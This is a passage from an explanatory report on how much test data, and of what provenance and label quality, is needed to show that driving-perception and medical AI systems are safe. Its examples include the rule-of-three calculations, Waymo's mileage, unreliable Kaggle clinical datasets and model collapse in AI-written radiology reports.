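Collecting 18,000 encounters without regard to conditions would be much easier, but it could leave the miss rate in some conditions uncertain. With no misses, the overall miss rate would be below 0.017%, but if only ten of the encounters happened on snowy rural roads at night, the miss rate there could still be as high as 26%. Drug-safety specialists have the same problem with side effects, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three applies to age and sex groups separately.

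The plan for 18,000 encounters is stricter than it looks, because a detector with a true miss rate of 0.1%, ten times better than required, would miss about 18 pedestrians over the whole test and fail. A detector would have an even chance of passing only if it missed about one pedestrian in 26,000. In another way the plan is more lenient than it looks, because its 95% confidence applies to each combination separately. Reaching 95% confidence in all 60 at once would take roughly 700 encounters per combination, or 42,000 altogether.

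Finer divisions quickly become impossible to test. Testing the road-sign detector in the AMLAS guidance across all 16,856 combinations of conditions would require about five million encounters. Engineers have to decide which conditions plausibly change the detector's performance and merge the others. They should explain each merger, because it assumes the detector works equally well across the merged conditions.

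### Why frames of one video are not independent

A car recording ten frames per second could collect 18,000 frames in half an hour, but many of them would show nearly the same scene. If the detector finds a child in one frame, it will almost certainly find the same child a tenth of a second later, in the same coat and against the same wall. Another 49 frames of that crossing add very little evidence of how well the detector works.

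Frames recorded during a single crossing add little independent information when their errors are strongly correlated. Under a standard formula from survey statistics, *m* frames with a correlation of *r* between their errors carry as much information as *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent frames. With 50 frames and a correlation of 0.9, that is 1.1 frames, so the whole crossing counts as roughly one trial.

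How closely errors are linked depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021) gives the example of a system that misjudges the position of an oncoming car. If rain interferes with the sensor, each error may be independent of the last, but if the car's paint reflects the signal badly, the error will recur for as long as the car is in view.

The choice of what to count as one sample can change the upper bound on a failure rate by a factor of 40. The validation set of the public driving dataset nuScenes has 6,019 annotated frames, taken half a second apart from 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. If a system had no failures on this set, counting frames would bound its failure rate at 0.05%, and counting scenes would bound it at 2%. Only 602 of the frames, from about 15 scenes, were recorded at night, so counting scenes would bound the night failure rate at 18%. *Uncertainty Evaluation to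 Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) compares frames with whole recorded sequences as the unit, and notes that even sequences are not fully independent if they come from one continuous drive, with the same car, day and weather.

The same mistake occurs in medicine when a patient in intensive care has an X-ray every morning and each image is counted as a separate case. Ten images of one collapsed lung are closer to one case than to ten.

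### The 275-million-mile problem

Applied to deaths on the road, the rule of three gives enormous numbers. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as people. Americans were dying in traffic at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If *R* is the chance of driving one mile without a death and *C* is the required confidence, the number of miles without a death is:

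> *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

At 95% confidence, the required distance is 3.00 divided by 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover it. At 50% confidence, a level carmakers sometimes use for components, about 64 million miles would be enough.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate it to within 20%, researchers would have to observe (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human death rate, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles at the time, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving before release.

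Fleets are now much larger than any in that calculation. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It had reported 220.6 million through March, so at that rate it probably passed 275 million in early July. Tesla's 9 billion miles are weaker evidence because a person was supervising and could prevent a crash.

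Waymo's mileage does not meet the condition of no deaths, however. In September 2025 a motorcyclist died after running into the back of a Waymo car, falling, and being hit by another vehicle, according to the news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The death counts even if the robotaxi did nothing wrong, because the human death rate includes crashes regardless of fault. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo considers its mileage too low to test fatal crashes separately.

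The evidence is much stronger for less extreme outcomes. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about three crashes where 58 would be expected. Waymo made this comparison itself, but a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, described in Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, found 81% fewer injury crashes over an earlier 50 million miles.

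A perfect record in a single city can mislead when it covers too few miles. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, which its page reports as a 100% reduction. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. Waymo also had no such crashes in Los Angeles, but over 67 million miles. The upper bound there is 0.045 per million miles, against a human rate of 0.15, so the improvement is clear.

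All of this applies only to the conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in cities with little or no snow, and it combines data from many software releases. Lorenzo Strigini, a safety researcher quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), notes that Kalra and Paddock's inference assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. A new release weakens that assumption, and driving another 275 million miles after each update isn't practical.

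Testing the camera and the lidar separately could reduce the data needed if their errors were independent. If each missed one pedestrian in 10,000, both would miss the same person only once in 100 million encounters, and engineers could verify each sensor's miss rate instead of the much lower combined rate. But with a correlation of just 0.01 between the errors, both would miss the same person about once in a million encounters, a hundred times more often. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test* (2021) describes correlations that low as rare, and showing that one exists also takes a lot of data. In one of the paper's calculations for better-than-human perception, even the best case needed about five billion test frames.

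### Why data is scarce

A disease can be so rare that researchers cannot collect enough cases. If it affects one person in 100,000, then 203 cases would be all the patients in a population of about 20 million, and they would be spread across dozens of hospitals with a handful in each.

Access to those patients' records is restricted. Patients gave their information to get treatment, and using it to develop a commercial product requires their consent or another legal basis. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the American, European and Chinese privacy laws that limit sharing between institutions. Removing names often doesn't make records anonymous, since a rare diagnosis combined with an age and a hospital can identify someone. Hospitals also have an incentive to keep records to themselves, because they bear the blame for a leak and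 the data has become valuable.

Labelling adds to the cost. Tian and colleagues report that industry estimates for large medical datasets run to millions of dollars and that labelling often takes years. If a radiologist needs two minutes per X-ray, three radiologists who each read 10,150 scans would spend about 1,015 hours in total, and 98% of the scans would show no collapsed lung. This is another reason developers search archives for positive cases.

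Carmakers more often lack data because dangerous situations are rare than because they need permission to use it. They also keep their recordings private, so a dangerous situation that one fleet has recorded 50 times may be missing from another company's data, and an outside assessor may have access to neither collection.

### What developers can obtain in late 2026

The European Health Data Space, a regulation that came into force in March 2025, is the European Union's main attempt to open up medical records. It will allow companies and researchers to apply to a national body for health data, including to train and test medical AI, and to analyse it in a secure computing environment. Most of the rules on such reuse do not apply until March 2029, so for now developers mostly have to negotiate with individual hospitals. Patients will be able to opt out, and assessors will need to check whether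 those who do differ from those who stay.

Researchers can already download many driving datasets. Abbaspour and colleagues describe several recent additions, including MAN TruckScenes and DriveLMM-o1. MAN TruckScenes covers heavy trucks and includes radar that measures height as well as distance. In DriveLMM-o1, released in 2025, annotators explain driving decisions step by step. Other new datasets cover slow-moving unmanned vehicles. These datasets help researchers compare methods and train early versions of a system, but they are less useful as final evidence that a particular car is safe, because its cameras sit at a different height and its intended roads may be in another country.

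### Pooling data and federated learning

The simplest way to get enough cases of a rare disease is to combine data from several hospitals. Twenty hospitals with ten confirmed cases each have 200 between them, close to what the sensitivity calculation requires. Their scanners and patients also vary more than those of any single hospital. But the hospitals have to agree on what counts as a case, and privacy rules may prevent them from putting the images in one place.

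In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model without sharing their images. A coordinator sends every hospital the same model. Each hospital trains it on its own scans and returns only the changed weights. The coordinator averages these, usually giving more influence to hospitals with more scans, and sends the new version out for another round. If a hospital with 8,000 scans returns 0.40 for some weight and one with 2,000 returns 0.60, the new value is 0.44.

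Sharing model weights instead of images solves part of the privacy problem. The weights can still reveal something about the training images, so projects often add noise or encryption, and noise reduces accuracy. Defects in the data are also harder to find, because no one at the centre can open an image to check a suspicious label. And averaging the weights by hospital size can produce a model that suits the other hospitals but not the smallest, which may be the only one with a certain scanner.

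The same arrangement is simpler for testing. Each hospital runs the finished model on its own cases and reports how many the model detected. Adding up the counts gives an overall sensitivity, and comparing them may reveal a site where the tool works badly, though ten cases per hospital will expose only large differences. Tian and colleagues see federated methods as promising but consider generalisation across institutions the main remaining barrier. Moving the model instead of the images does not remove differences in how hospitals take and label X-rays.

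### Collecting the missing cases

Developers who control the recording can seek out the data they lack. A car driven only at dusk, near schools and parks, could collect recordings of children's crossings many times faster than one that records around the clock. When planning such drives, Abbaspour and colleagues also count the cost of storing, labelling and training on the data.

Targeted collection changes the mix of cases, and the developer must correct for that when stating an overall result. Suppose half the test encounters happen at dusk, where the detector misses 10%, and half in daylight, where it misses 1%. The test average is 5.5%. If dusk accounts for only 2% of real driving, the miss rate on the road is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.2%. The assessor needs both this corrected figure and the 10% dusk rate, because people crossing at dusk face the higher rate.

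### Simulation and synthetic images

Developers create data for cases that are too rare or dangerous to collect. In a conventional driving simulator, programmers build streets and people as three-dimensional models, and the software calculates what a camera would record. Adver-City, a dataset that Abbaspour and colleagues describe, uses the CARLA simulator to recreate dangerous road layouts from accident reports and adds glare and heavy fog. Because the simulator places every pedestrian, it can generate the labels automatically.

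A driving world model, such as NVIDIA's Cosmos, learns from recorded video to predict how a scene will continue. It can then generate new scenes, such as a child running out on a street where none did. These can look more natural than a simulator's scenes, but the model infers how the child moves and how headlights reflect off a wet road from its recordings, not from rules a programmer wrote. Events that are rare on the road are usually rare in those recordings too.

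Medical researchers generate X-rays and scans with similar methods. Tian and colleagues cite early work in which artificial images of liver lesions improved a classifier. They conclude that generated data now comes close to real data for some types of image and some tasks, but that gaps remain in privacy, fairness and clinical validity. They also warn of model collapse, where generators trained repeatedly on the output of other generators lose the variety of the original data. The rare cases that developers wanted to generate tend to disappear early. Developers therefore need to keep the real images and label the artificial ones so that nobody later mistakes them for real ones.

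Imperfect synthetic data can still be useful for training. For example, 500 artificial X-rays of collapsed lungs without a drain might help a model find the edge of the lung, which would improve its results on real patients. The developer can check this by testing the model on real patients, and discard the artificial X-rays if they don't help.

When simulated data is used for testing, no such check remains. The test measures only how well the detector handles the simulator's pedestrians, so the rule of three applies only to them. Kläs and colleagues estimate the effect of this limitation by assuming that a component fails every time it operates outside its test conditions. In their stop-sign example, such cases make up 0.05% of uses and so account for a quarter of the permitted failure rate of 0.2%.

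The same reasoning applies to simulation. Suppose a detector passes 18,000 independent simulated encounters without a miss, which puts its miss rate in the simulator below 0.017%. If 2% of real encounters involve something the simulator cannot reproduce, the worst-case miss rate on the road is just over 2%. Another million simulations would not bring it below 2%. Only evidence from real roads can show whether the 2% estimate is right, or whether the detector can handle those encounters.

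Waymo reports that it reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in place of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Using real crashes makes the test more convincing than using invented scenes. But all of those crashes began with human mistakes, so the test provides little evidence about crashes that an automated driver might cause and a person would not.

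Laboratory medicine has a similar practice. The respiratory test's protocol allowed for archived and contrived specimens when too few patients had rare infections. Laboratories make contrived specimens by adding a known organism to a sample. These specimens can show that the test reacts to the organism, but not how often it would miss the infection in patients who arrive late or whose swab was badly taken.

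Simulated failures are more informative than simulated successes. If a detector misses children in dark coats in the simulator, engineers can use a few dozen real recordings to check whether it also misses them in reality. If it misses nobody in the simulator, they still have to collect the 43 real crossings.

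## Tracing where data came from

A sample-size calculation assumes that every case in the test is real. Suppose a carmaker buys 43 recordings of children crossing at dusk, but 20 of them came from a simulator. A detector that found every child in the 23 real recordings could still miss up to 12% of children at real dusk crossings. Counting the recordings would not reveal the simulated ones, and watching them might not either if the simulation is good. The buyer needs the data's provenance, which is the record of where, when, how and from whom it came, and what anyone has done to it since.

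### What the record contains

A provenance record covers much the same points for an X-ray as for a test drive.

| | Chest X-ray | Test drive |
|---|---|---|
| Source | hospital, department and image archive | fleet operator, vehicle and route |
| Dates | day of the scan and day of export | start and end of recording, and the clock used |
| Selection | search terms, exclusions and how many images they removed | reason for the drive, and the rule for keeping or deleting footage |
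| Device | make, model and software version, fixed or portable | make, position and software version of each sensor |
| Calibration | date and result of the last quality check | measured sensor positions and clock offsets, with dates |
| Permission | patient consent or an ethics committee's waiver, and limits on reuse | legal basis for filming people in public, and limits on reuse |
| Later changes | resizing, removal of names, new labels | compression, blurring of faces, new labels |

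An assessor would learn from the selection entry, for example, that the Munich team searched radiology reports and so probably missed most of the collapses that radiologists had overlooked. Pedersen and colleagues saw from the device entry how few of their PadChest cases came from one make of scanner. Nobody can repeat that count on ChestX-ray14, because the National Institutes of Health released it as ordinary image files without the scanner's make.

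Some later changes are deliberate and sensible, but they still need an entry. To protect privacy, a hospital may shift all the dates in a patient's record by a random amount. Unless the hospital notes this, a developer could wrongly conclude that an image predates a scanner's software update. A carmaker that blurs faces in its training images should also note this, since faces on the road will not be blurred when the detector is in use.

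### Documentation, versions and lineage

Most datasets come with some description, but its quality varies widely. *Dataset documentation for responsible AI* points out that health data reflects the setting that produced it, and that the people who assemble a dataset cannot always remove the resulting biases. But they can document its purpose and recommended use so that developers know what to expect. The AI-READI project, funded by the National Institutes of Health, went further by publishing a separate protocol, *A Manual of Procedures* (2026), for its type 2 diabetes dataset.

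A dataset's description goes out of date as soon as someone corrects a label, so developers also need version control. Every release of the dataset gets its own number and a list of changes, and the old releases stay available. Suppose a triage tool finds 190 of 203 collapsed lungs in version 1.0 of a test set, a sensitivity of 93.6%. Radiologists then decide that six of the 13 missed cases were normal, and two patients whose collapsed lungs had been found withdraw their consent. On version 1.1, the same tool finds 188 of 195, or 96.4%. Anyone comparing the two results without the version numbers would think the tool had improved.

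A lineage record links each trained model to the dataset version it was trained on, and each version to the original files and the programs that processed them. Suppose engineers discover in July that the lidar clock on one test car was wrong for two weeks in March. A lineage record lets them look up which drives the car made in those weeks, which labelled frames came from those drives and which released detectors were trained on those frames, so they don't have to guess or retrain everything. Lineage systems usually identify files by a hash, a short code calculated from the contents, which also helps expose deliberate tampering.

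### The TRIPOD+AI and STANDING Together checklists

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item checklist for research papers on models that predict a diagnosis or a future illness. Several items concern provenance. Authors should state the source of the data and why they chose it, the dates of collection, the number and location of the hospitals or clinics, and who was eligible. They should also describe any processing and quality checks, how they handled missing values, which ethics committee approved the work, and whether others can obtain the data. They should also report what treatments patients had received, which in a paper on ChestX-ray14 would have included chest drains.

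The checklist has no item for a scanner's software version or the dataset's version. Collins and colleagues describe it as guidance on reporting, not as a way to judge quality. Authors should acknowledge anything they do not know, which means a paper can follow the checklist faithfully and still rest on data of unknown origin.

*Machine learning–based prediction of in-hospital deep vein thrombosis* is a good example of how to document where reused data came from. It uses a public dataset on stroke patients and reports which four hospitals in Chongqing supplied the data, the enrolment period (June 2017 to July 2023), the age limits and the reasons for excluding patients. It also mentions that the public files do not record nationality or ethnicity.

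The STANDING Together recommendations address gaps like that last detail. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) published them in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* after four rounds of voting by more than 350 people from 58 countries. According to *Data Fit for Health Equity*, under the recommendations people who publish datasets should be open about limitations and biases, and developers should investigate how bias could enter their models. The two checklists work best together because TRIPOD+AI covers the paper about a model, while STANDING Together covers the dataset as well, including one published before anyone has built a model.

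### Two Kaggle datasets with no known source

Kaggle is a Google-owned website where anyone can upload data. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology (QUT), was looking there for data that researchers had used to build clinical prediction models, and could not find out where some of it came from. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) checked two popular datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, against nine TRIPOD+AI items. Both scored zero out of nine, according to the university's own account (QUT, 2026). Neither dataset had any information on when, where, why or how it was collected.

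The contents were also odd. The stroke table describes just over 5,000 people and the diabetes table 100,000. According to ERR Novaator's *Inimeste ravi toetavad TI-mudelid põhinevad kohati kahtlastel andmetel*, an Estonian report on an early version of the study, those 100,000 people had only 18 different blood glucose values between them. Thousands of records were duplicates, and very few values were missing. The person who uploaded the stroke data attributed it to a confidential source, and the person who uploaded the diabetes data declined to name a source, citing privacy rules. Gibson and colleagues could not verify that either dataset was authentic, but they did not call them fake.

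They found 125 published studies that had built prediction models on these tables, 104 of them on the stroke data. There was evidence of clinical use for three models, and a medical device patent cited another. ERR Novaator mentions hospitals in Spain and Indonesia, and a heart clinic in the United States that tried a model on a small group of patients. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* adds that researchers had turned 11 more models into tools for computers or phones, and that two of these tools were still online. Nobody has established how many patients these models affected, or whether any were harmed.

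Some authors replied that they had only wanted to test their algorithms. That is a fair use of data of unknown origin, and *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* does this openly. It states that its 1,000 records are of unknown origin and may be real, partly synthetic or wholly synthetic, and it uses them only as a benchmark. But 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers that Gibson and colleagues examined made practical recommendations.

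The datasets gained credibility simply by being used. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* recounts that when Gibson and the statistician Adrian Barnett questioned one paper, its corresponding author cited 25 others that had used the same data. Papers that named a source contradicted each other, citing clinics in Bangladesh, the World Health Organization or the consultancy McKinsey. The models also appeared in 86 review articles, whose readers were unlikely to check the original table.

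Studies that use the same dataset are not independent of one another, even if the data are genuine. Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026), in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, reviewed 169 studies of kidney disease and kept a separate record of which ones reused the same data, so as not to count repeated tests as replication. Only four of the studies had tested a model on an independent outside group of patients.

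By 10 July 2026, journals had retracted seven articles based on the two Kaggle datasets. The stroke table stayed online and researchers went on using it. A new preprint that month justified using the data on the grounds that more than 100 articles had done so, a figure from Barnett's work warning against the data. In August, *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models* used the table to illustrate a statistical method and described it as a "retrospective cohort", a term for a group of real patients whose records researchers examine afterwards.

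### Film stars in a stroke dataset

Barnett and Gibson then found a third dataset, a folder of 1,024 photographs that supposedly showed different people with facial drooping from a stroke. It contained Sylvester Stallone as Rambo, and George Clooney, Angelina Jolie and Daniel Craig each appeared more than once. Many of the other pictures showed Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis unrelated to stroke, and some were of children. A paper in *Scientific Reports* had used the folder to train a model for detecting strokes in real time.

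A Kaggle spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the site relies on users to describe where their data comes from, that synthetic data is "entirely legitimate" there, and that such datasets are for benchmarking and development, not medical decisions. Kaggle's position is reasonable, because a site with more than half a million datasets cannot investigate each one, and programmers need practice data. But the policy leaves checking to whoever downloads the data. In this case, neither the authors nor the journal's reviewers stopped a model trained partly on data that included film stars.

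Kaggle removed the photographs for breach of copyright, not because of scientific objections. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* reports that Barnett traced four of them to an article in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association*. The journal complained, and Kaggle had taken the folder down by July. The page now shows only an error message, so developers who had already downloaded the photographs would not learn there what was wrong with them. *Scientific Reports* had retracted the paper on 29 June.

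It is too early to say how common such datasets are, but Barnett's team plans to audit 100 more from Kaggle to find out. *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, 2026) describes at least one close parallel. Someone had collected unverified photographs of children from websites about autism, and more than 90 papers used them before a reviewer warned about the problem. Dominy reports a proposal to create a register of validated datasets and have journals refuse papers that use any others. A register would help, but refusing all papers that use unregistered data would also exclude sound data that nobody has yet paid to have validated.

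### The merged COVID-19 collections

The origins of a dataset can also be lost when every image in it is real. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers rushed to build models to recognise the disease on chest X-rays. *Creating strong predictive models in oncology* counts more than 1,000 papers on the topic. Few hospitals had many cases to share, so volunteers compiled public datasets from journal articles, websites and each other's datasets, and published them under new names.

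In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* (2021), Roberts, Driggs and colleagues examined 62 studies in detail and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. They used the term "Frankenstein datasets" for datasets merged from several collections. If one collection already contains another, a developer can train on the first and test on the second without realising that they share images. Many studies also took their comparison X-rays from a collection of children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were adults, so a model could score well by telling children from adults. Recording an age range and hospital name with each image would have exposed both problems before training began.

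Datasets still reappear under new names. The *Clinical Stroke Risk Prediction Dataset* (2026) has its own permanent identifier on another repository, but the fields in its description match those of the Kaggle stroke table. Someone would have to compare the records to find out whether the data is the same.

### Screening a dataset for authenticity

Anyone judging an unfamiliar dataset can start by checking whether its documentation gives the source, period and method of collection. If any of these is missing and nobody can supply it, there is little reason to spend more time on the data. If all three are there, the following checks take a few hours and would have exposed most of the cases above.

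A good first step is to count duplicate records, ignoring the identity number because a copied patient may have a new one. A match is more suspicious when the fields are more precise. Many people share an age, sex and smoking status, but two patients are unlikely to also share a body mass index to one decimal place and an exact glucose level.

Missing values can also help show where a table came from. If staff fail to record each of ten fields for 3% of patients, and the gaps are independent, only 0.97¹⁰, or 74%, of the records will be complete. In a table of 5,000 patients, about 1,300 would have at least one gap. A table with hardly any gaps may be fabricated, but it may also come from a careful trial, or someone may have deleted the incomplete records. The documentation should include the reason for the lack of gaps.

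The next check is to plot each field and compare it with what the instrument can produce. Laboratories often report glucose in whole milligrams per decilitre, and a large group that includes people with diabetes will have values from about 70 to well over 300. That allows more than 200 different readings, so finding only 18 among 100,000 people is implausible unless someone has grouped the values. Fields should also agree with one another. Blood pressure should tend to rise with age, and a toddler recorded as married is probably an error. For a test drive, the wheel speed should match the distance between satellite positions, and the shadows should match the sun's height at the stated time.

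A reverse image search shows where else a photograph has appeared online. Barnett and Gibson used one to identify the Bell's palsy pictures. Nobody should upload confidential X-rays to a public search engine, but a developer can run a program locally that compares them with copies of the well-known public collections.

The last and most valuable check is to contact the source. The assessor should find the hospital's address somewhere other than the dataset's page, then ask whether the hospital supplied the data, under which approval, and how many records it exported. If the hospital confirms 5,110 patients but the file holds 5,600, there is a problem that plotting the data would not show. If an uploader will not name the source even in confidence, the data may still be used for teaching or testing software, but not as evidence that a clinical tool is safe.

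### What a clever fabrication would pass

These checks catch careless work. *Synthetic Stroke Prediction Dataset* (Uddin, 2025) contains 50,000 records generated with GPT-4o, a language model, and includes missing values added on purpose so that users could practise dealing with them. Uddin labels the data as synthetic, but if somebody copied the file and removed the label, a count of missing values would not show that the data were synthetic.

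Ordinary cleaning can also hide the evidence. *A Multi-Source Integrated Clinical Dataset for Stroke Risk Prediction* combined several health datasets from Kaggle, removed duplicates and filled in the missing values. These steps are routine, but they erase two of the signs that made Barnett and Gibson suspicious. Screening should therefore start from the rawest version available, which for this dataset is the unprocessed files, kept as a separate layer.

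A more capable forger could train a generator on real patient data. The distributions would look right, the fields would agree, and a reverse image search would find nothing because the images would be new. Only checking with the source could expose such a dataset, and only if the source is independent of the forger. In 2020 *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted COVID-19 studies based on records that the company Surgisphere said it had gathered from hundreds of hospitals. The company would not let independent reviewers see the full data. For a high-risk tool, an assessor should be able to pick records at random and have the hospital find the original scans.

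### Models with undisclosed training data

A developer that adapts a general-purpose model can trace its own dataset and still not know what the model was originally trained on, because the companies that make such models seldom disclose their training data in detail. The European Union's AI Act requires them to publish a summary of that data, but an assessor cannot determine from a summary of broad sources whether a particular X-ray was included.

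This matters for testing because nobody outside the company can check whether the model has already been exposed to the test dataset. One of the eight models that Li and colleagues tested had been exposed to theirs.

False material is harder to trace. Researchers invented a disease called bixonimania and published a paper about it to see whether chatbots would repeat the claim. According to KevinMD's *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot* (2026), the paper appeared on 15 March 2024, and by 13 April Microsoft's Copilot was describing the disease as real but relatively rare. Gemini, Perplexity and ChatGPT also treated it as real. Four weeks is a short time to retrain a model, so Copilot may have found the paper through a live web search. Whether a chatbot found a claim by search or learned it in training affects the remedy, since a company can block a web page in minutes but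 cannot easily remove something a model has learned.

Developers who use such a model can ask the supplier for the date its training data ends and test on scans taken after it, which the model cannot have trained on. They also need to know when the supplier changes the model, because the new version may have a later date. These steps don't show what data the model learned from, so the case for safety has to depend more on test data with a complete record.

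### AI-written text in medical records

Hospitals increasingly use language models to draft radiology reports and discharge summaries. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that nearly a third of US hospitals had deployed generative AI in clinical work and another quarter planned to do so soon. The drafts stay in patients' records, which developers later use as training data.

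Suppose a hospital sees 200 collapsed lungs in a year. The program that drafts its radiology reports writes "no acute findings" for 20 faint ones, and the radiologists correct half of these. The archive then lists 190 collapsed lungs and records the other ten as normal. If a new triage tool tested on this archive finds 171 of the 190 and also misses the ten recorded as normal, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but its true sensitivity is 85.5%. Radiologists working without the program also overlook faint collapses, but they do not all overlook the same ones, whereas a popular program can make the same kind of error in every hospital that uses it.

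He and colleagues tested this loop unchecked. They trained a model on real clinical text, had it generate new text, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on that output alone. They repeated the cycle for four generations. When they started with 216,307 radiology reports, the vocabulary fell from 12,078 words to about 200, and mentions of masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sample they examined.

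In another experiment the models wrote reports on 9,781 real chest X-rays. Only the training text was synthetic, but the reports still got worse. By the fourth generation, fewer than 1% of them were unique. The share of reports that gave an all-clear when the X-ray showed a serious condition rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

The results for collapsed lungs are hard to reconcile. In one passage, detection falls from 82% to 30%. In another, the models report a collapsed lung in 95% of all images, yet also class 95% of the images as normal. A program may have counted phrases such as "no pneumothorax" (no collapsed lung) as detections. The other measures clearly show an overall decline, but neither figure for collapsed lungs is reliable enough to quote without an explanation from the researchers.

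The usual checks could miss this kind of decline. On a smaller set of clinical notes, the models became about 45 times worse at predicting real text but more confident about synthetic text. A hospital that tested such a model on recent records partly written by AI might therefore see an improvement. A shrinking vocabulary is not a reliable warning either. When He and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger model on eye-clinic notes, the vocabulary more than tripled, largely because the model added irrelevant words.

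The experiment is a worst case, since no hospital trains only on the previous model's output with no human corrections, and the models were small by current standards. Even in the first generation, which was trained on real discharge summaries, two physicians had to change 57% of the text. In the last two generations, they had to change 88%. The speed of the decline is probably a poor guide to how a modern system would behave, but its direction fits the model collapse that Tian and colleagues warn about.

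Mixing in real reports helped, and larger shares of them helped more, while adding more synthetic text did not help. He and colleagues also recommend filtering out poor synthetic text, but the evidence for that is weaker than they suggest. When a quarter of the training reports were real, the final model used 93 different words with filtering and 43 without it. For comparison, the run without any real reports had started with 3,611.

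Developers can mix in human-written text only if they can tell it apart from AI-written text. Hospitals can make that possible by storing each AI draft beside the signed report, with the program's name and version. Developers can then see what the radiologist changed. An unchanged draft does not prove that the radiologist agreed with it, because a busy radiologist may have signed it without looking closely. Before a scan with an unchanged draft goes into a test set, someone has to read the scan again without seeing the draft.

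## Labelling clinical data when experts disagree

A radiologist who rereads a scan may disagree with the first reading, and the developer then has to decide which answer becomes the label. Evidence from outside the scan, such as the findings of an operation or the patient's later health, can sometimes show which reading was right, but it is expensive, exists for only some patients and can be wrong.

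### Where diagnostic labels come from

The table lists the usual sources roughly in order of validity, meaning how well the label matches the patient's true condition.

| Source of the label | Validity | Cost | Patients it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue or surgery | usually the highest, because someone examines the disease directly | very high, with some risk to the patient | people whom doctors saw no reason to operate on, or who were too frail |
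| Follow-up | high if the disease becomes obvious with time, lower if treatment changes its course | low per patient, but slow | people who move away, change hospital or die of something else |
| Expert panel | good for anything the image shows | several specialists' time for every scan | few at first, but developers often drop cases that split the panel |
| Single reader | as for a panel, with one person's habits and lapses added | moderate | few |
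| Text mined from reports | depends on both the report and the program that reads it | very low | people whose report omits the finding |
| Billing codes | usually the lowest, because hospitals assign them for payment and statistics | almost nothing | people whose condition was too minor to code |

The ranking of reference standards depends on the disease. Doctors do not take a tissue sample to confirm a collapsed lung, so the best available reference is a CT scan. An expert panel reading the X-ray cannot label a collapse that the X-ray does not show.

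Dental research shows how much this limit can matter. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* reviews 44 studies of AI that looks for inflammation at the tip of a tooth's root. In 33 of them, the reference was a person's reading of the same image that the model received, and in one more the reference was unclear. The review also cites experiments on jaws from human cadavers, in which researchers checked the images against tissue under a microscope. Readers found 27% of the diseased roots on a single digital X-ray and 89% on a three-dimensional scan. A model that agreed with those readers on every X-ray would have a measured sensitivity of 100% but would miss almost three-quarters of the diseased roots. The gap was smaller in a study of dogs, where dental X-rays had a sensitivity of 77%.

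### Why surgery is an imperfect reference for endometriosis

In endometriosis, tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body, often on the ovaries or bowel. Doctors have long confirmed the diagnosis by laparoscopy, in which a surgeon looks inside the abdomen with a camera and often removes tissue for a pathologist to examine. Deslandes, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *The problem with the ‘truth’* why neither the surgeon's inspection nor the pathologist's examination is reliable enough to count as the truth.

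Surgeons can miss endometriosis because a cyst may be hidden inside an ovary, and deep disease may lie under scar tissue or within the muscle of the bowel. Some lesions are transparent, and pathologists have found endometriosis in tissue that looked normal. Surgeons also diagnose endometriosis where there is none, because they want to give the patient an answer and tend to remove anything that looks slightly abnormal. Pathologists can correct only some of these errors, because some surgeons burn lesions away and leave nothing to examine, and samples may be too small or too damaged to read. European and Australasian guidelines no longer name surgery as the gold standard for diagnosis.

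These errors are most misleading when a new tool can detect something the surgeon cannot. If an ultrasound model correctly finds deep endometriosis behind scar tissue and the surgeon reports nothing, the evaluation counts the finding as a false alarm.

Surgical labels also come from an unrepresentative group of patients. Doctors operate mainly on people they already expect to have the disease, so the dataset contains few people with mild or unusual forms and almost none without symptoms. A model trained on it learns to recognise the patients doctors already investigate. It may do much worse on patients whose disease doctors overlook, and these patients would gain most from a new test.

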